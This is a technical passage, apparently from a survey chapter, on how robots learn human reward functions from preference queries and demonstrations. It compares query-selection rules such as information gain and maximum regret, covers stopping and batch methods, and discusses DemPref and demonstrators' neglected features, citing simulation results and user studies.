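CRED's advantage was statistically significant except in accuracy against the random pool on the table task, where both methods had a few outliers. The researchers assigned the participants' preferences, telling them to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt. They then scored the learned reward against exact weights, such as −5 for asphalt and −2 for grass. Participants knew only that grass might use more energy, not how heavily to weigh it, so some of the error may come from their own view of that trade-off.

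The random pool did much worse with people than the simulation suggested. With simulated users on the delivery task, CRED beat every alternative except random trajectories in random environments. These trajectories did not have to reach the destination, so they covered a wider range of features, and a simulated user could compare them easily. Real participants found them harder to interpret, and the rewards learned from their answers were less accurate than CRED's.

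## Choosing queries people can answer, and when to stop

A question that would halve the learner's uncertainty doesn't help if the person can't answer it. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues describe a household robot that must learn how fast to move when it reaches for plates. The person's favourite speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, so in theory the most efficient question is whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1. A reliable answer would rule out half the range, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart.

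A choice between 2 and 8 metres per second also divides the range at 5. Suppose the person's favourite speed is 7, and their reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from it. Under the standard response model with β = 1, they pick the faster option 55% of the time in the first question and 98% in the second.

### Two identical drives

Volume removal gives both questions the same score if the learner computes it with the standard model. Worse, Bıyık and colleagues proved that no query scores higher than one whose options are all identical.

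The proof is short. Take a query with K options, and let p_k be the probability of answer k, averaged over the learner's belief. Answer k removes 1 − p_k of the volume, so the expected volume removed is

Σ p_k (1 − p_k) = 1 − Σ p_k²

The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when each of them is 1/K. No query can therefore score more than 1 − 1/K. If all the options are the same trajectory, the standard model predicts that a person will pick each with probability 1/K, whatever their weights. The query reaches the maximum score, and the answer leaves the belief exactly as it was. (The printed proof squares the probabilities before averaging them over the belief, whereas the learner averages first. The bound is the same either way.)

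An "about equal" button only partly solves this. With δ = 1, a query comparing two identical drives still scores 0.64, close to the maximum of 0.67 for three possible answers.

The theorem does not apply to the algorithm that Sadigh and colleagues published in 2017. For identical drives, the algorithm's simplified factor is 1 regardless of the weights and the answer, so the score is 0, the lowest possible. Slightly different drives score only a little higher. With the four equally likely candidates from the earlier example, φ = (0.2, −0.2) scores 0.06, compared with 0.30 for φ = (2, −2). Under the standard model, both score 0.5.

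Bıyık and colleagues attributed the good results of earlier work to the search usually stopping at a local optimum before it finds the useless global one. For the 2017 algorithm as published, the simplified factor alone can explain the good results. The 2019 experiments used the standard model for both selection rules, so they did not test the 2017 algorithm itself. They are good evidence against volume removal with the standard model, which later work had adopted, but only indirect evidence against the original algorithm.

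### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing the query with the largest *information gain*, the amount by which the learner expects its uncertainty about the weights to fall. The idea was already established in other kinds of active learning, where David MacKay had set it out in 1992. If H is uncertainty in bits, the gain is

gain(Q) = H(w) − E_q[H(w | q)]

Here q is the answer, and E_q averages over the answers the learner expects. In this form, the learner would have to work out a new belief for every possible answer to every query it considers. Bayes' rule gives an easier route. Since P(w | q) / P(w) = P(q | w) / P(q), the average logarithm of the left side, which is the gain, equals the average logarithm of the right side:

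gain(Q) = H(q) − E_w[H(q | w)]

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable their answer would still be to somebody who knew their weights, averaged over the belief. A good query therefore has an answer that the learner can't predict but the person can give with confidence. With M samples of the weights, the calculation is

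gain(Q) ≈ (1/M) Σ_q Σᵢ P(q | wᵢ) · log₂[ P(q | wᵢ) / p_q ]

where p_q is the average of P(q | wᵢ) over the samples. This takes about as much computation as volume removal.

The table applies both rules to the four candidates, using the standard model.

| φ (speed, gap) | Volume-removal score | Learner's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
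| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| (2, −2) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| (20, −20) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.065 | 0.935 |

Volume removal scores the first, third and fourth queries equally, and it ranks the query with identical drives above the second query, even though the second provides some information. Information gain ranks the query with identical drives last. The second and third queries are about equally hard for the person to answer, but the third provides three times as much information because its answer is harder for the learner to predict.

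All this depends on the response model, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. If the learner assumes that the person rarely makes mistakes, the second term nearly vanishes and the problem of near-identical options returns. For example, a learner that assumed β = 10 would expect 0.25 bits from φ = (0.2, −0.2), but a person whose true β is 1 would supply only 0.004 bits. The model also treats two drives as hard to compare only when their rewards are close, though a person may struggle for other reasons, such as having too many cars to watch.

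The learner can estimate β or δ for each person, and choose queries by averaging the gain over the values that are still plausible. This takes much more computation, so Bıyık and colleagues tested a less demanding version that learns the weights and δ together. With 100 simulated people whose δ ranged from 0 to 2, queries with an "about equal" button still worked better than forced choices, although knowing δ helped. *Asking Smarter Questions* extends the response model to attention. Before each query, the learner sets the coefficients according to which features it predicts the person will attend to. Information gain then favours pairs of trajectories that differ in the features being learned.

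The 2019 paper also claimed that choosing one question at a time by information gain has a guarantee like that of volume removal. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a longer journal paper, corrected this, because information gain is submodular but not adaptive submodular. Earlier questions can only reduce what a later one adds when averaged over all possible answers, but a particular answer can make a later question more informative. If the learner is 90% sure how an infallible person will answer a question, the answer carries 0.47 bits. If a surprising reply to another question first reduces that confidence to 50%, the answer carries one bit.

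### The 2019 experiments

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, driving, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches for a goal past an obstacle. For each task they drew 100 sets of true weights at random and simulated the answers with the standard model. The learner picked every query from the same pool of 500,000 pairs of trajectories, generated with random actions. Weight alignment rose faster with information gain than with the other rule on all four tasks, with or without an "about equal" option.

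Information gain also did better than volume removal when the researchers searched over continuous actions instead of exhaustively searching a pool, which they did for every task except the Fetch arm. The exhaustive search could have put volume removal at a disadvantage, since it removes the local optima that supposedly protect that method.

They also counted how often the simulated person picked the drive with the lower reward. The figures are averages per run.

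| Task | Wrong answers, forced choice: volume removal | Wrong answers, forced choice: information gain | Wrong / "about equal": volume removal | Wrong / "about equal": information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 / 11.4 | 1.1 / 6.3 |
| Driving | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 / 11.0 | 1.7 / 9.0 |
| Tossing | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 / 10.7 | 1.3 / 8.8 |
| Fetch arm | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 / 11.3 | 1.6 / 9.1 |

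With forced choices, information gain led to between 31% and 53% fewer wrong answers than volume removal, and the reduction was largest in the early questions. However, it led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random queries did, so most of its advantage over volume removal arose because volume removal's questions were unusually hard.

The "about equal" button reduced wrong answers under both rules. The "about equal" answers were also useful, since discarding them slowed learning on every task except the linear system, where it made little difference.

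The user studies had 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. On each task, they then answered 15 forced-choice queries from each rule, mixed in random order so that they couldn't tell which rule had produced a query. After every query, they rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

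On all three tasks, participants rated the information-gain queries as easier than the volume-removal queries (p < .005). Volume removal produced several pairs that people could not tell apart, while information gain largely avoided such pairs. This difference was significant for driving (p < .05) and tossing (p < .005) but not for the Fetch arm.

At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, each person watched one trajectory for each rule, planned with the weights learned under that rule. They preferred the one from information gain on both tasks (p < .05). The researchers skipped this test for the Fetch arm because planning its trajectory would have taken too long. This comparison is the most relevant because it concerns what the machine does, but each person saw only one pair of trajectories per task.

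Bıyık and colleagues cite later work by Habibian and colleagues, which found that even easy questions may mislead people into thinking the robot hasn't learned something it has. If a robot asks only about what it is uncertain of, its questions need not reveal what it has already learned.

### When to stop asking

The expected gain usually shrinks as the belief narrows, and at some point another question is not worth the person's time. Bıyık and colleagues therefore gave each query a cost, c(Q), and had the learner choose the query with the largest difference

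gain(Q) − c(Q)

The learner stops when even the best query has a negative value. A query's cost can represent the time it takes to answer, how many similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the options are to interpret.

The 2019 paper presents this as the optimal stopping rule, based on an argument from diminishing gains. If the best question's information gain is now 0.1 bits less than its cost, each further question should lose at least as much, so no series of questions can have a positive net gain. This argument holds for a series fixed in advance, but it fails when the learner can choose its next question after hearing an answer, because a surprising answer can make another question more valuable.

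A small example shows the failure. Suppose three candidate reward functions have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the person never makes mistakes, and each question carries a penalty of 0.5 bits. The best single question separates the first candidate from the other two. It gains 0.47 bits on average, which is less than the penalty, so the learner stops under the rule. But the learner could ask that question and, if the first candidate turned out to be wrong, ask a second to separate the other two. The second question would be needed one time in ten and would then gain a full bit. On average, the whole plan gains 0.57 bits and has a penalty of 0.55, so it is worthwhile. The loss from stopping early is tiny here, and the rule remains a sensible approximation.

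Setting the cost is harder than applying the rule, because the cost has to be in bits. One way is to decide how much of the person's time one bit justifies. If it justifies a minute, a comparison that takes 12 seconds has a cost of 0.2 bits. Of the queries in the earlier table, the learner would then ask φ = (2, −2), which gains 0.25 bits, but not φ = (2, 0), which gains 0.08.

Bıyık and colleagues instead tuned the cost by simulation. For each of 100 simulated people, they found the first query at which weight alignment had stayed within a band of 0.02 for three queries in a row, and recorded the cost that would have stopped the learner there. They used the average of these costs as the cost for 100 new simulated people. On all four tasks, the rule stopped close to the point where the total gain minus the total cost was highest. But a cost set this way reflects when learning levels off for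 a typical simulated person, not the value of a person's time, and a designer can find it only if the simulated people resemble the real ones.

They also tried a cost that is lower for queries people can interpret more easily. It equals a constant ε, minus the largest difference in any one feature, plus the second largest. With two features, φ = (2, −2) has cost ε, while φ = (3, 0.5), where the drives differ mainly in speed, has cost ε − 2.5. Using this cost means adding feature differences to bits, so its effect depends on the units of the features. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) includes a baseline that makes the conversion explicit. In it, a robot chooses between asking for a preference and asking for a demonstration of a skill, and a scale factor makes the costs comparable with the gains.

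A learner can stop before it has learned the reward. If no available pair of drives differs in lane-keeping, no query can provide information about the lane-keeping weight, and the learner will stop without having learned it. Stopping shows only that, according to the response model, the remaining queries are not worth asking.

### Good behaviour without exact weights

A bit of information about the weights may also leave the machine's behavior unchanged. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), an earlier paper on CRED, reports tests with ten simulated users. CRED's queries had higher information gain at the start than those of the alternatives, and its final error in the reward was 84% lower than the best alternative's on a grid task and 97% lower on a street map. But policy accuracy was only 5 percentage points higher on the grid task and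 1 point higher on the street map. On the street map, it was already about 90% before the first question, since any reasonable reward made the robot head for its destination.

An example with three available drives shows why this happens. In the units of the earlier example, drive X has a speed of 2 and a gap of 0, drive Y has a speed of 0 and a gap of 2, and drive Z has 1.5 of each. The weights (1, 0) make X the best drive, and (0, 1) make Y the best. Both balanced candidates, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), make Z the best, with a score of 2.1. If earlier answers have left only these two candidates, the car would drive Z whether the person preferred X or Y. Asking them to choose between X and Y would still gain 0.03 bits, so a learner that maximizes information gain with no query cost would ask.

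#### Maximum regret

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, proposed asking about the mistake that would matter most. *Regret* here is what the person loses if the machine acts on the wrong weights. For each pair of plausible weight vectors w and w′, the learner plans the best trajectories, ξ_w and ξ_w′, and computes

b(w) · b(w′) · { [R_w(ξ_w) − R_w(ξ_w′)] + [R_w′(ξ_w′) − R_w′(ξ_w)] }

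where b is the belief. The first bracket is the loss if w is true and the machine acts on w′, and the second is the loss the other way round. The learner then shows the person the two trajectories with the highest value. Wilde and colleagues define the losses as ratios of costs, but the version with differences, which Bıyık uses, is easier to follow.

In the example with three drives, the speed-only and gap-only candidates have the largest combined regret, so the learner asks about X and Y first. If the person cares only about speed, driving Y instead of X loses 2 units of reward. If the person cares only about the gap, driving X instead of Y also loses 2, for a total of 4. The regret between the two balanced candidates is 0, so the learner would never ask a question just to separate them.

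Wilde and colleagues compared the rule with information gain in simulations of ten queries, repeated 200 times. They measured the error in the weights and the *path error*, which is the extra cost of the learned trajectory under the person's true weights.

- On the driving task from 2019, with four features, maximum regret learned faster between the second and eighth queries. Information gain was slightly ahead at the end and had the smaller error in the weights.
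- With more driving features, information gain made little progress after the sixth query and ended with a median path error of about 0.05, though a quarter of its runs were considerably worse. Under maximum regret, three quarters of the runs were close to zero by the eighth query.
- A mobile robot had to find a route among 18 areas that a user might like or dislike, which gave it 19 weights to learn. With maximum regret, nearly every run found the best route within five queries. With information gain, the median error reached zero at the eighth query, but the average was still about 0.15. The errors in the weights were equally large under both rules.

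On the driving tasks, information gain selected queries from 500,000 random pairs, while maximum regret selected them from pairs of 200 optimal trajectories. This difference does not explain the results, because they did not change when information gain used the optimal trajectories too.

The queries were also easier to answer. On the basic driving task, the simulated person had a 94% chance of picking the better option under maximum regret, compared with 84% under information gain. The figures were 96% and 92% on the extended task, and both were 99% on the route task. Each trajectory in a query is the best possible for one plausible set of weights, and a large regret means that a person with either set would clearly prefer their own trajectory. Someone with weights in between may still find the choice hard. Wilde and colleagues did not test the rule with real people.

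They also checked whether a small error on the training scenario predicts good driving in others. Across five new driving scenarios, path error in training correlated at 0.92 with path error in the new scenario, while error in the weights correlated at 0.28. In the route task, neither measure predicted performance on new routes. Each weight belonged to one place on the map, and learning about one route revealed little about another.

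The maximum regret rule needs a planner that can find the best trajectory for any weights, as Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. Once the trajectories exist, scoring a pair takes little computation because the learner doesn't have to consider each possible answer. Maximum regret is a good choice when the machine has one well-defined task, many weights and a reliable planner. Information gain is safer when the reward will also be used for tasks that haven't been specified yet, since a weight that makes no difference to the current task may matter in a later one.

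#### Thompson sampling

In *Thompson sampling*, the learner draws two sets of weights from its belief, plans the best trajectory for each, and asks the person to compare the trajectories. In the three-drive example, before any answers, it would draw X a quarter of the time, Y a quarter and Z half. The two draws would match 37.5% of the time, and the learner would then have to draw again. As the belief narrows, the learner increasingly shows the person trajectories it predicts they will like.

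Bıyık and colleagues, who include the rule in the APReL library, credit its use here to Tucker and colleagues and say it aims to keep regret low during the questioning. This matters when the person has to experience the options physically. Tucker's group used preferences to tune the gait of an exoskeleton, and the wearer has to walk with every gait being compared, so an uncomfortable gait is worse than an uninformative one. When the options are videos, watching a bad drive does no harm, so there is less reason to avoid showing it.

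Some methods let the designer set the balance between comparing strong candidates and asking about uncertain comparisons. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does this with a number α, which controls how the learner chooses a rival for a candidate. At α = 1, the learner chooses the rival from other strong candidates, which refines the top of the ranking. At α = 0, it chooses the rival for which it is least sure of the probability of winning.

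An older rule from Akrour and colleagues also aims to find a good policy. It estimates how good the better of the new and current policies will be. Akrour and colleagues used an approximation of this rule that works in large continuous search spaces but lacks the exact rule's near-optimality guarantee.

#### Rewards that behave the same

Maximum regret considers only the best trajectory. Ellis and colleagues let the designer define what counts as similar behaviour. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when two reward functions agree in the way that matters. They might rank a set of trajectories in the same order, for example, or predict the same answers to a set of comparisons. The learner then chooses the query after which two random draws from its belief will agree most:

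maximize over Q: Σ_q E[ P(q | w) · P(q | w′) · f(w, w′) ] / E[ P(q | w) ]

For each possible answer, the learner takes pairs of samples from its current belief and averages how much the two samples in each pair agree, giving more weight to pairs in which both samples make the answer likely. It doesn't need to sample a new belief for every query it considers, or to plan the best trajectory for each sample.

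Let f be 1 when two candidates rank the same one of the three drives highest, and 0 otherwise. For two draws from the initial belief, the probability that f is 1 is 0.375. After the person chooses between X and Y, this probability rises to 0.447, whichever drive they pick. If only the two balanced candidates remain, it is already 1, and no question can raise it.

The function can also use trajectories from a different setting, which is the method's main advantage. Ellis and colleagues tested it in three simulations in which the learner asked its questions in one setting and needed the reward in another:

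1. *Artificial data.* The reward had 15 features, and ten of them followed a different distribution in the second setting.
2. *Feeding a patient.* The learner asked about one model of robot arm (a Sawyer) and used the reward on another (a Jaco).
3. *Judging writing.* The learner asked about comments from a Reddit forum on pet health and applied the reward to comments from one on philosophy.

The new rule produced rewards that transferred better than those from information gain in all three, by up to 85%. In each case, it also used examples from the second setting, which information gain did not, so the improvement reflects both the rule and that extra knowledge. A program answered the queries, choosing the better option about 95% of the time, so the experiments did not test whether the queries were easy for people.

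Choosing f was also less straightforward in practice than in theory. For the Reddit comments, the version designed to predict answers was better at ranking than the version designed for ranking. Ellis and colleagues suggest that choosing one query at a time may be the cause. The rule is most useful when the designer knows where the machine will operate and can collect trajectories from there. Without that knowledge, f can only describe agreement in the training setting.

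*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes a more cautious method with the same aim. The method measures how much uncertainty remains for the intended application and selects the feedback that reduces it most in the worst case, rather than on average. It can choose among different kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations from different environments.

Another comparison suggests that information gain can also require more queries than necessary when the aim is only to predict preferences. In the simulations of *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a learner needed 958 random queries to reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10%. It needed 563 with information gain and 413 with a rule that concentrates on options near the boundary between preferred and rejected. The researchers argue that with many dimensions,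 large regions have almost no data, and plausible reward functions give different predictions there simply because they extrapolate differently. Information gain can select queries to resolve those differences even when doing so would improve few predictions.

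## Reducing waiting time and the number of questions

When Palan and colleagues had 15 people teach a Fetch robot arm, the computer took about 45 seconds to generate each preference query. Each person answered 15 queries and so waited about 11 minutes in total, and several complained about the wait. A learner can shorten such sessions by computing its questions faster or asking fewer, but a learner that does less computation for each question usually has to ask more.

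### Several questions at a time

Much of the waiting occurs because the learner draws new samples of the weights and searches for the next query after every answer. In *batch* selection, it chooses b queries (often ten) from the same belief and updates the belief only when it has all the answers. Several people with similar preferences can then answer at once. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose batches of comparisons partly for this reason. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses batches of 50 because waiting for each label before choosing the next query is often impractical.

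The drawback is that the learner must choose all b queries before it receives any answers. It can't just take the b queries with the highest scores, because these tend to be near-copies of one another. Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to every ratio of distance weight to speed weight from 0 to 4, and the person never makes mistakes. The best single question compares two drives that tie at a ratio of 2, and it provides one bit of information. Questions whose drives tie at 1.99 and 2.01 are almost as good, but asking all three provides only 1.05 bits. Questions with ties at 1, 2 and 3 provide 2 bits together, although the ones at 1 and 3 would provide only 0.81 bits each alone.

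Repeating a query is less wasteful when answers are noisy. In the earlier four-candidate example, asking the query φ = (2, −2) once gains 0.25 bits, and asking it twice gains 0.43 bits in total.

There are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten queries from a shortlist of 200, so the learner can't score every possible batch. Bıyık and Sadigh shortlisted the 200 highest-scoring queries from their pool of 500,000 and tried four ways of picking ten:

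- *Greedy selection* takes the ten highest scores and ignores any overlap.
- *Medoid selection* sorts the shortlist into ten clusters with similar feature differences and takes the most central query from each.
- *Boundary medoid selection* does the same, but uses only queries on the outer boundary of the shortlist, which tend to lie further apart.
- *Successive elimination* finds the two most similar queries, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten remain.

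The two medoid methods don't use the scores after making the shortlist, but successive elimination uses them throughout, so it never discards the best single query.

Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, proposed a way to weigh informativeness and variety together. A *determinantal point process* is a probability distribution over sets that favours sets whose members differ. In its simplest form, a batch of two queries with scores q₁ and q₂ has a probability proportional to

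q₁² q₂² (1 − S²), where S = exp(−|φ₁ − φ₂|² / 2σ²)

S measures the similarity between two feature differences. It is 1 when they are the same and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. Two queries that each score 0.9 and have a similarity of 0.99 get a value of 0.013. Two queries that score 0.9 and 0.5 and have a similarity of 0.1 get 0.20, so the second pair is 15 times as probable.

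For larger batches, the formula becomes the determinant of a matrix that combines all the scores and similarities. Finding the most probable batch is NP-hard, so the learner builds a batch by repeatedly adding the query that raises the determinant most. A parameter, γ, controls how much weight the scores get. In the 2019 reward-learning tests, γ made little difference, and the driving task used γ = 0. Variety seems to have mattered more than the scores once the learner had a shortlist of good queries.

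However, the distance between feature differences is an imperfect measure of variety, because φ and −φ are far apart even though they represent the same question with the two drives swapped.

### What batches save and what they cost

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) compared the methods on five simulated tasks, using information gain as the score. For each task, 100 simulated people answered 60 questions each (90 for landing a spacecraft). The determinantal method learned fastest on every task except the spacecraft, where successive elimination did. Greedy selection was the worst overall. The simulated people never made mistakes, which probably exaggerated the harm from redundant questions.

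Both papers also timed the computation. The table gives the average number of seconds per query, with a range across the batch methods.

| Task | One at a time, 2018 | Batches of ten, 2018 | One at a time, 2024 | Batches of ten, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79 | 5.3–5.7 | 36 | 2.9–3.3 |
| Tossing | 149 | 3.8–4.3 | 46 | 2.9–3.3 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 177 | 4.1–4.2 | 69 | 3.0–3.4 |
| Swimming robot | 189 | 3.8–4.1 | 146 | 2.9–3.3 |

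At the 2024 speeds, 60 driving questions would involve 36 minutes of waiting one at a time and about three minutes in batches.

Batching accounts for only part of the difference. The one-at-a-time learner synthesized its queries by continuous search, while the batch methods chose theirs from a pool, and the researchers acknowledge that this biases the comparison. The figures allow a rough correction. A batch of ten driving queries took about 30 seconds in 2024, presumably spent mostly on drawing samples and scoring the pool. A learner that chose single queries from the same pool would repeat that work each time, so it would need nearly 30 seconds per query, compared with 36 for synthesis. Batching therefore explains most of the time saved in driving. For the swimming robot, switching to a pool probably made the learner about five times as fast, and batching sped it up by a further factor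 of ten.

The learner gains less from each answer when it chooses questions in batches. The clearest evidence comes from the linear system in the 2018 paper, where the learner could choose feature differences directly and the simulated answers were noisy. Choosing questions one at a time gave the highest alignment for a given number of answers. Among the batch methods, successive elimination did best on average and greedy selection did worst, though it was still better than random queries. On the tossing and spacecraft tasks, however, the one-at-a-time learner did poorly even for the same number of answers, apparently because its continuous search stopped at poor local optima.

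The theory allows for a much larger loss. Bıyık and Sadigh prove that, with volume removal, greedy selection and successive elimination need at most b times as many questions for the same guarantee, where b is the batch size. If the guarantee required 23 single questions, it would require up to 230 in batches of ten. This bound is pessimistic because the proof treats every query in a batch except the best as worthless.

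Both papers suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later, because the first answers are the most informative.

In a user study, ten people each answered 150 driving queries and 150 tossing queries, all chosen by successive elimination. The researchers judged that about 70 queries were enough for safe and sensible driving and 100 for tossing. They did not compare this method with choosing queries one at a time. Answering 70 queries means watching 140 clips, which is a lot to ask of someone who wants to adjust how their car drives.

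### Starting from a demonstration

Palan and colleagues reduced the number of questions by asking for a demonstration first. Their method, DemPref, assumes that a person is more likely to demonstrate a trajectory with a higher reward. If the person gives demonstrations ξ₁ to ξ_n, the belief before the first question is

P(w | demonstrations) ∝ P(w) · exp(β_D w · [Φ(ξ₁) + … + Φ(ξ_n)])

The coefficient β_D says how far to trust demonstrations, and it can be lower than the coefficient for choices. Take the earlier example with three available drives and four candidates, and set β_D to 1. If the person demonstrates drive Z, which has a speed of 1.5 and a gap of 1.5, each of the balanced candidates rises from 0.25 to 0.32, and the other two fall to 0.18. (The formula leaves out a term for the other drives the person could have made. Including it would give 0.29 and 0.21.)

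In simulation, learning from queries alone took about 30 queries in driving, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching with a robot arm to match the alignment reached with one demonstration and ten queries. The paper describes runs of only 25 queries, so the figures of 30 and 35 may be extrapolations. Starting with three demonstrations was better than starting with one for the spacecraft and, early on, for driving. For the robot arm, three demonstrations were worse than one but still better than none. Good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, and three poor ones make the learner more confident in the wrong weights.

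DemPref can also keep using the demonstration after the first step. In a variant called *iterated correction*, each query shows the demonstration beside two new trajectories, and the person ranks all three. The top-ranked trajectory replaces the demonstration in the next query. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. In the driving task, ten of these queries were as effective as far more than 25 ordinary ones, although ranking three trajectories takes more effort than choosing between two.

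In the user study, 15 people taught the physical Fetch arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. They used both DemPref (one demonstration and 15 queries) and inverse reinforcement learning (five demonstrations), then watched the arm perform in a changed layout. Participants thought the robot trained with DemPref did the task better, and they preferred to use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both). They did not find it easier to use (p = 0.30). Many of the robots trained only on demonstrations never tried to reach the goal, because the learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the block.

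This is good evidence that queries can correct a reward learned from a few clumsy demonstrations. It is weaker evidence that a demonstration reduces the number of questions needed, because no participant used queries alone. That claim rests on the simulations, in which a program produced the demonstrations by planning with the true weights.

### Why the demonstration should come first

Bıyık and colleagues argue in the longer journal paper that the learner should collect demonstrations before it asks questions. A demonstration provides the same expected information before or after the questions, since the person produces it without any input from the learner. But if the learner already has the demonstration, it can avoid asking about what the demonstration has settled.

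The proof splits the total information into what the demonstration provides and what the answers add. A learner that has seen the demonstration picks the question that adds the most, so it does at least as well as a learner that picks without seeing the demonstration. This reasoning is sound for a single question, but for a series the proof also assumes that picking the best next question each time yields the best series, which isn't always true.

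The simulations support the conclusion, but the benefit is small. In tests with 100 random reward functions per task, putting the demonstration first gave consistently higher alignment over 15 questions, but having a demonstration at all mattered much more than when it came. The researchers used only one demonstration because the benefit of putting demonstrations first nearly disappeared with more.

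### Features the demonstrator neglected

A demonstration can also mislead. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person teaching a robot to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person cares about how close the cup gets to a laptop, but can't control everything at once and concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions. The cup therefore passes the laptop at varying distances, and a standard learner wrongly concludes that the laptop doesn't matter.

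Their model gives each feature i its own coefficient, β_i, for how carefully the demonstrator attended to it:

P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁(ξ) + … + β_dw_dΦ_d(ξ))

If β_i is 0, the demonstration has the same probability for every value of w_i, so we can't tell from the data whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or neglected it.

Merker and colleagues look for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. A feature that the person controls carefully should vary little. To judge whether the variation is small, the learner compares it with the variation produced by simulated robots that optimize the feature and by simulated robots that ignore it. A language model helps exclude features irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the doubtful features and asks for more demonstrations.

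The same researchers later objected that this sends the person back to a task they have already struggled with. Using demonstrations as a prior for preference queries, as DemPref does, is no solution by itself, because the prior inherits the errors and the learner spends its first questions undoing them. Their method in *Asking Smarter Questions* corrects the prior before the first question. It summarizes the belief from the demonstrations as a normal distribution, then treats three groups of features differently:

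- For well-taught features, it keeps the average weights and the uncertainty from the demonstrations.
- For neglected features, it discards what the demonstrations implied and makes the prior flat.
- For irrelevant features, it centres the weights on zero. A language model votes ten times on whether each feature is relevant, and a more decisive vote for irrelevance holds the weight closer to zero.

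Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the unmodified information-gain rule selects questions about them.

The second part of the method is an explanation. One participant in the DemPref study had found the queries hard to understand. In this method, the robot tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on it. The learner then assumes that the person considers only that feature, and sets the coefficients of all other features to zero when it interprets the answers.

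#### The simulations

Merker and colleagues simulated two tasks for a robot arm, carrying a utensil near a stove and carrying a coffee cup near a laptop. Each task had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, and the simulated demonstrator neglected one or two of the relevant features. They measured the true reward of the 20 trajectories that ranked highest under the learned weights.

Averaged over all 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the corrected prior beat the standard one by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. These averages are a better guide to what a designer can expect than the largest advantage, which was 30.8% after four questions in one combination. In that combination, the demonstrator neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

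Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features. Without correction, the normal approximation performed slightly worse than the original belief.

When the demonstrator had neglected one feature, explanations helped at first, but performance then peaked and declined. The answers provided information about the neglected feature but not about how to balance it against the others. As its weight grew, the weights on the other features had to shrink, because the weight vector's length can't exceed 1. If the weight on the neglected feature reaches 0.9, for example, the vector of the remaining weights can have a length of at most 0.44.

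#### The user study

Twelve people answered queries about the coffee task under four conditions, with and without the corrected prior and with and without an explanation. In each condition, they answered ten queries with the distance to the laptop as the neglected feature and ten with the distance to a person. The improvements below are relative to the condition with neither the corrected prior nor an explanation, in standard deviations of the individual differences. Workload is on a scale from 0 to 100.

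| Condition | Improvement in reward | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 24.7 |
| Corrected prior | 1.36 | 25.1 |
| Explanation | 1.55 | 17.6 |
| Both | 5.84 | 17.2 |

All three improvements were significant, and the combined effect of the two aids was larger than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the queries easier to answer (p = 0.002) and their purpose clearer (p = 0.026). Participants' rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly.

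The effect of 5.84 is extremely large, partly because of the study's design. A program supplied the same flawed demonstrations to everyone, and the researchers told participants what to value, so participants had little room to differ. The study shows that people can answer focused questions well, but it doesn't show how the method performs when people provide their own demonstrations and answer according to their own preferences.

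Participants found answering queries much less physically demanding (3.8 out of 100) than 12 other people in the earlier study had found guiding the arm by hand (31.7). Overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but that difference was not significant.

### If the diagnosis or the attention model is wrong

In the user study, the learner was always told which feature the demonstrations had neglected. In practice it would have to infer this, and how much harm a mistake does depends on its direction.

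Mistaking a well-taught feature for a neglected one is fairly harmless. The learner discards good evidence and starts with a worse reward, as happened in some of the simulations. But it then asks about the feature and recovers.

The opposite mistake is harder to correct. If the learner treats a neglected feature as well taught, it keeps the misleading weight and is unlikely to ask about it. With explanations, it also sets that feature's coefficient to zero, so no answer can correct the weight directly. This could easily happen if the laptop stood in a far corner during every demonstration, because the distance to it might vary little and the learner could mistake that for careful control.

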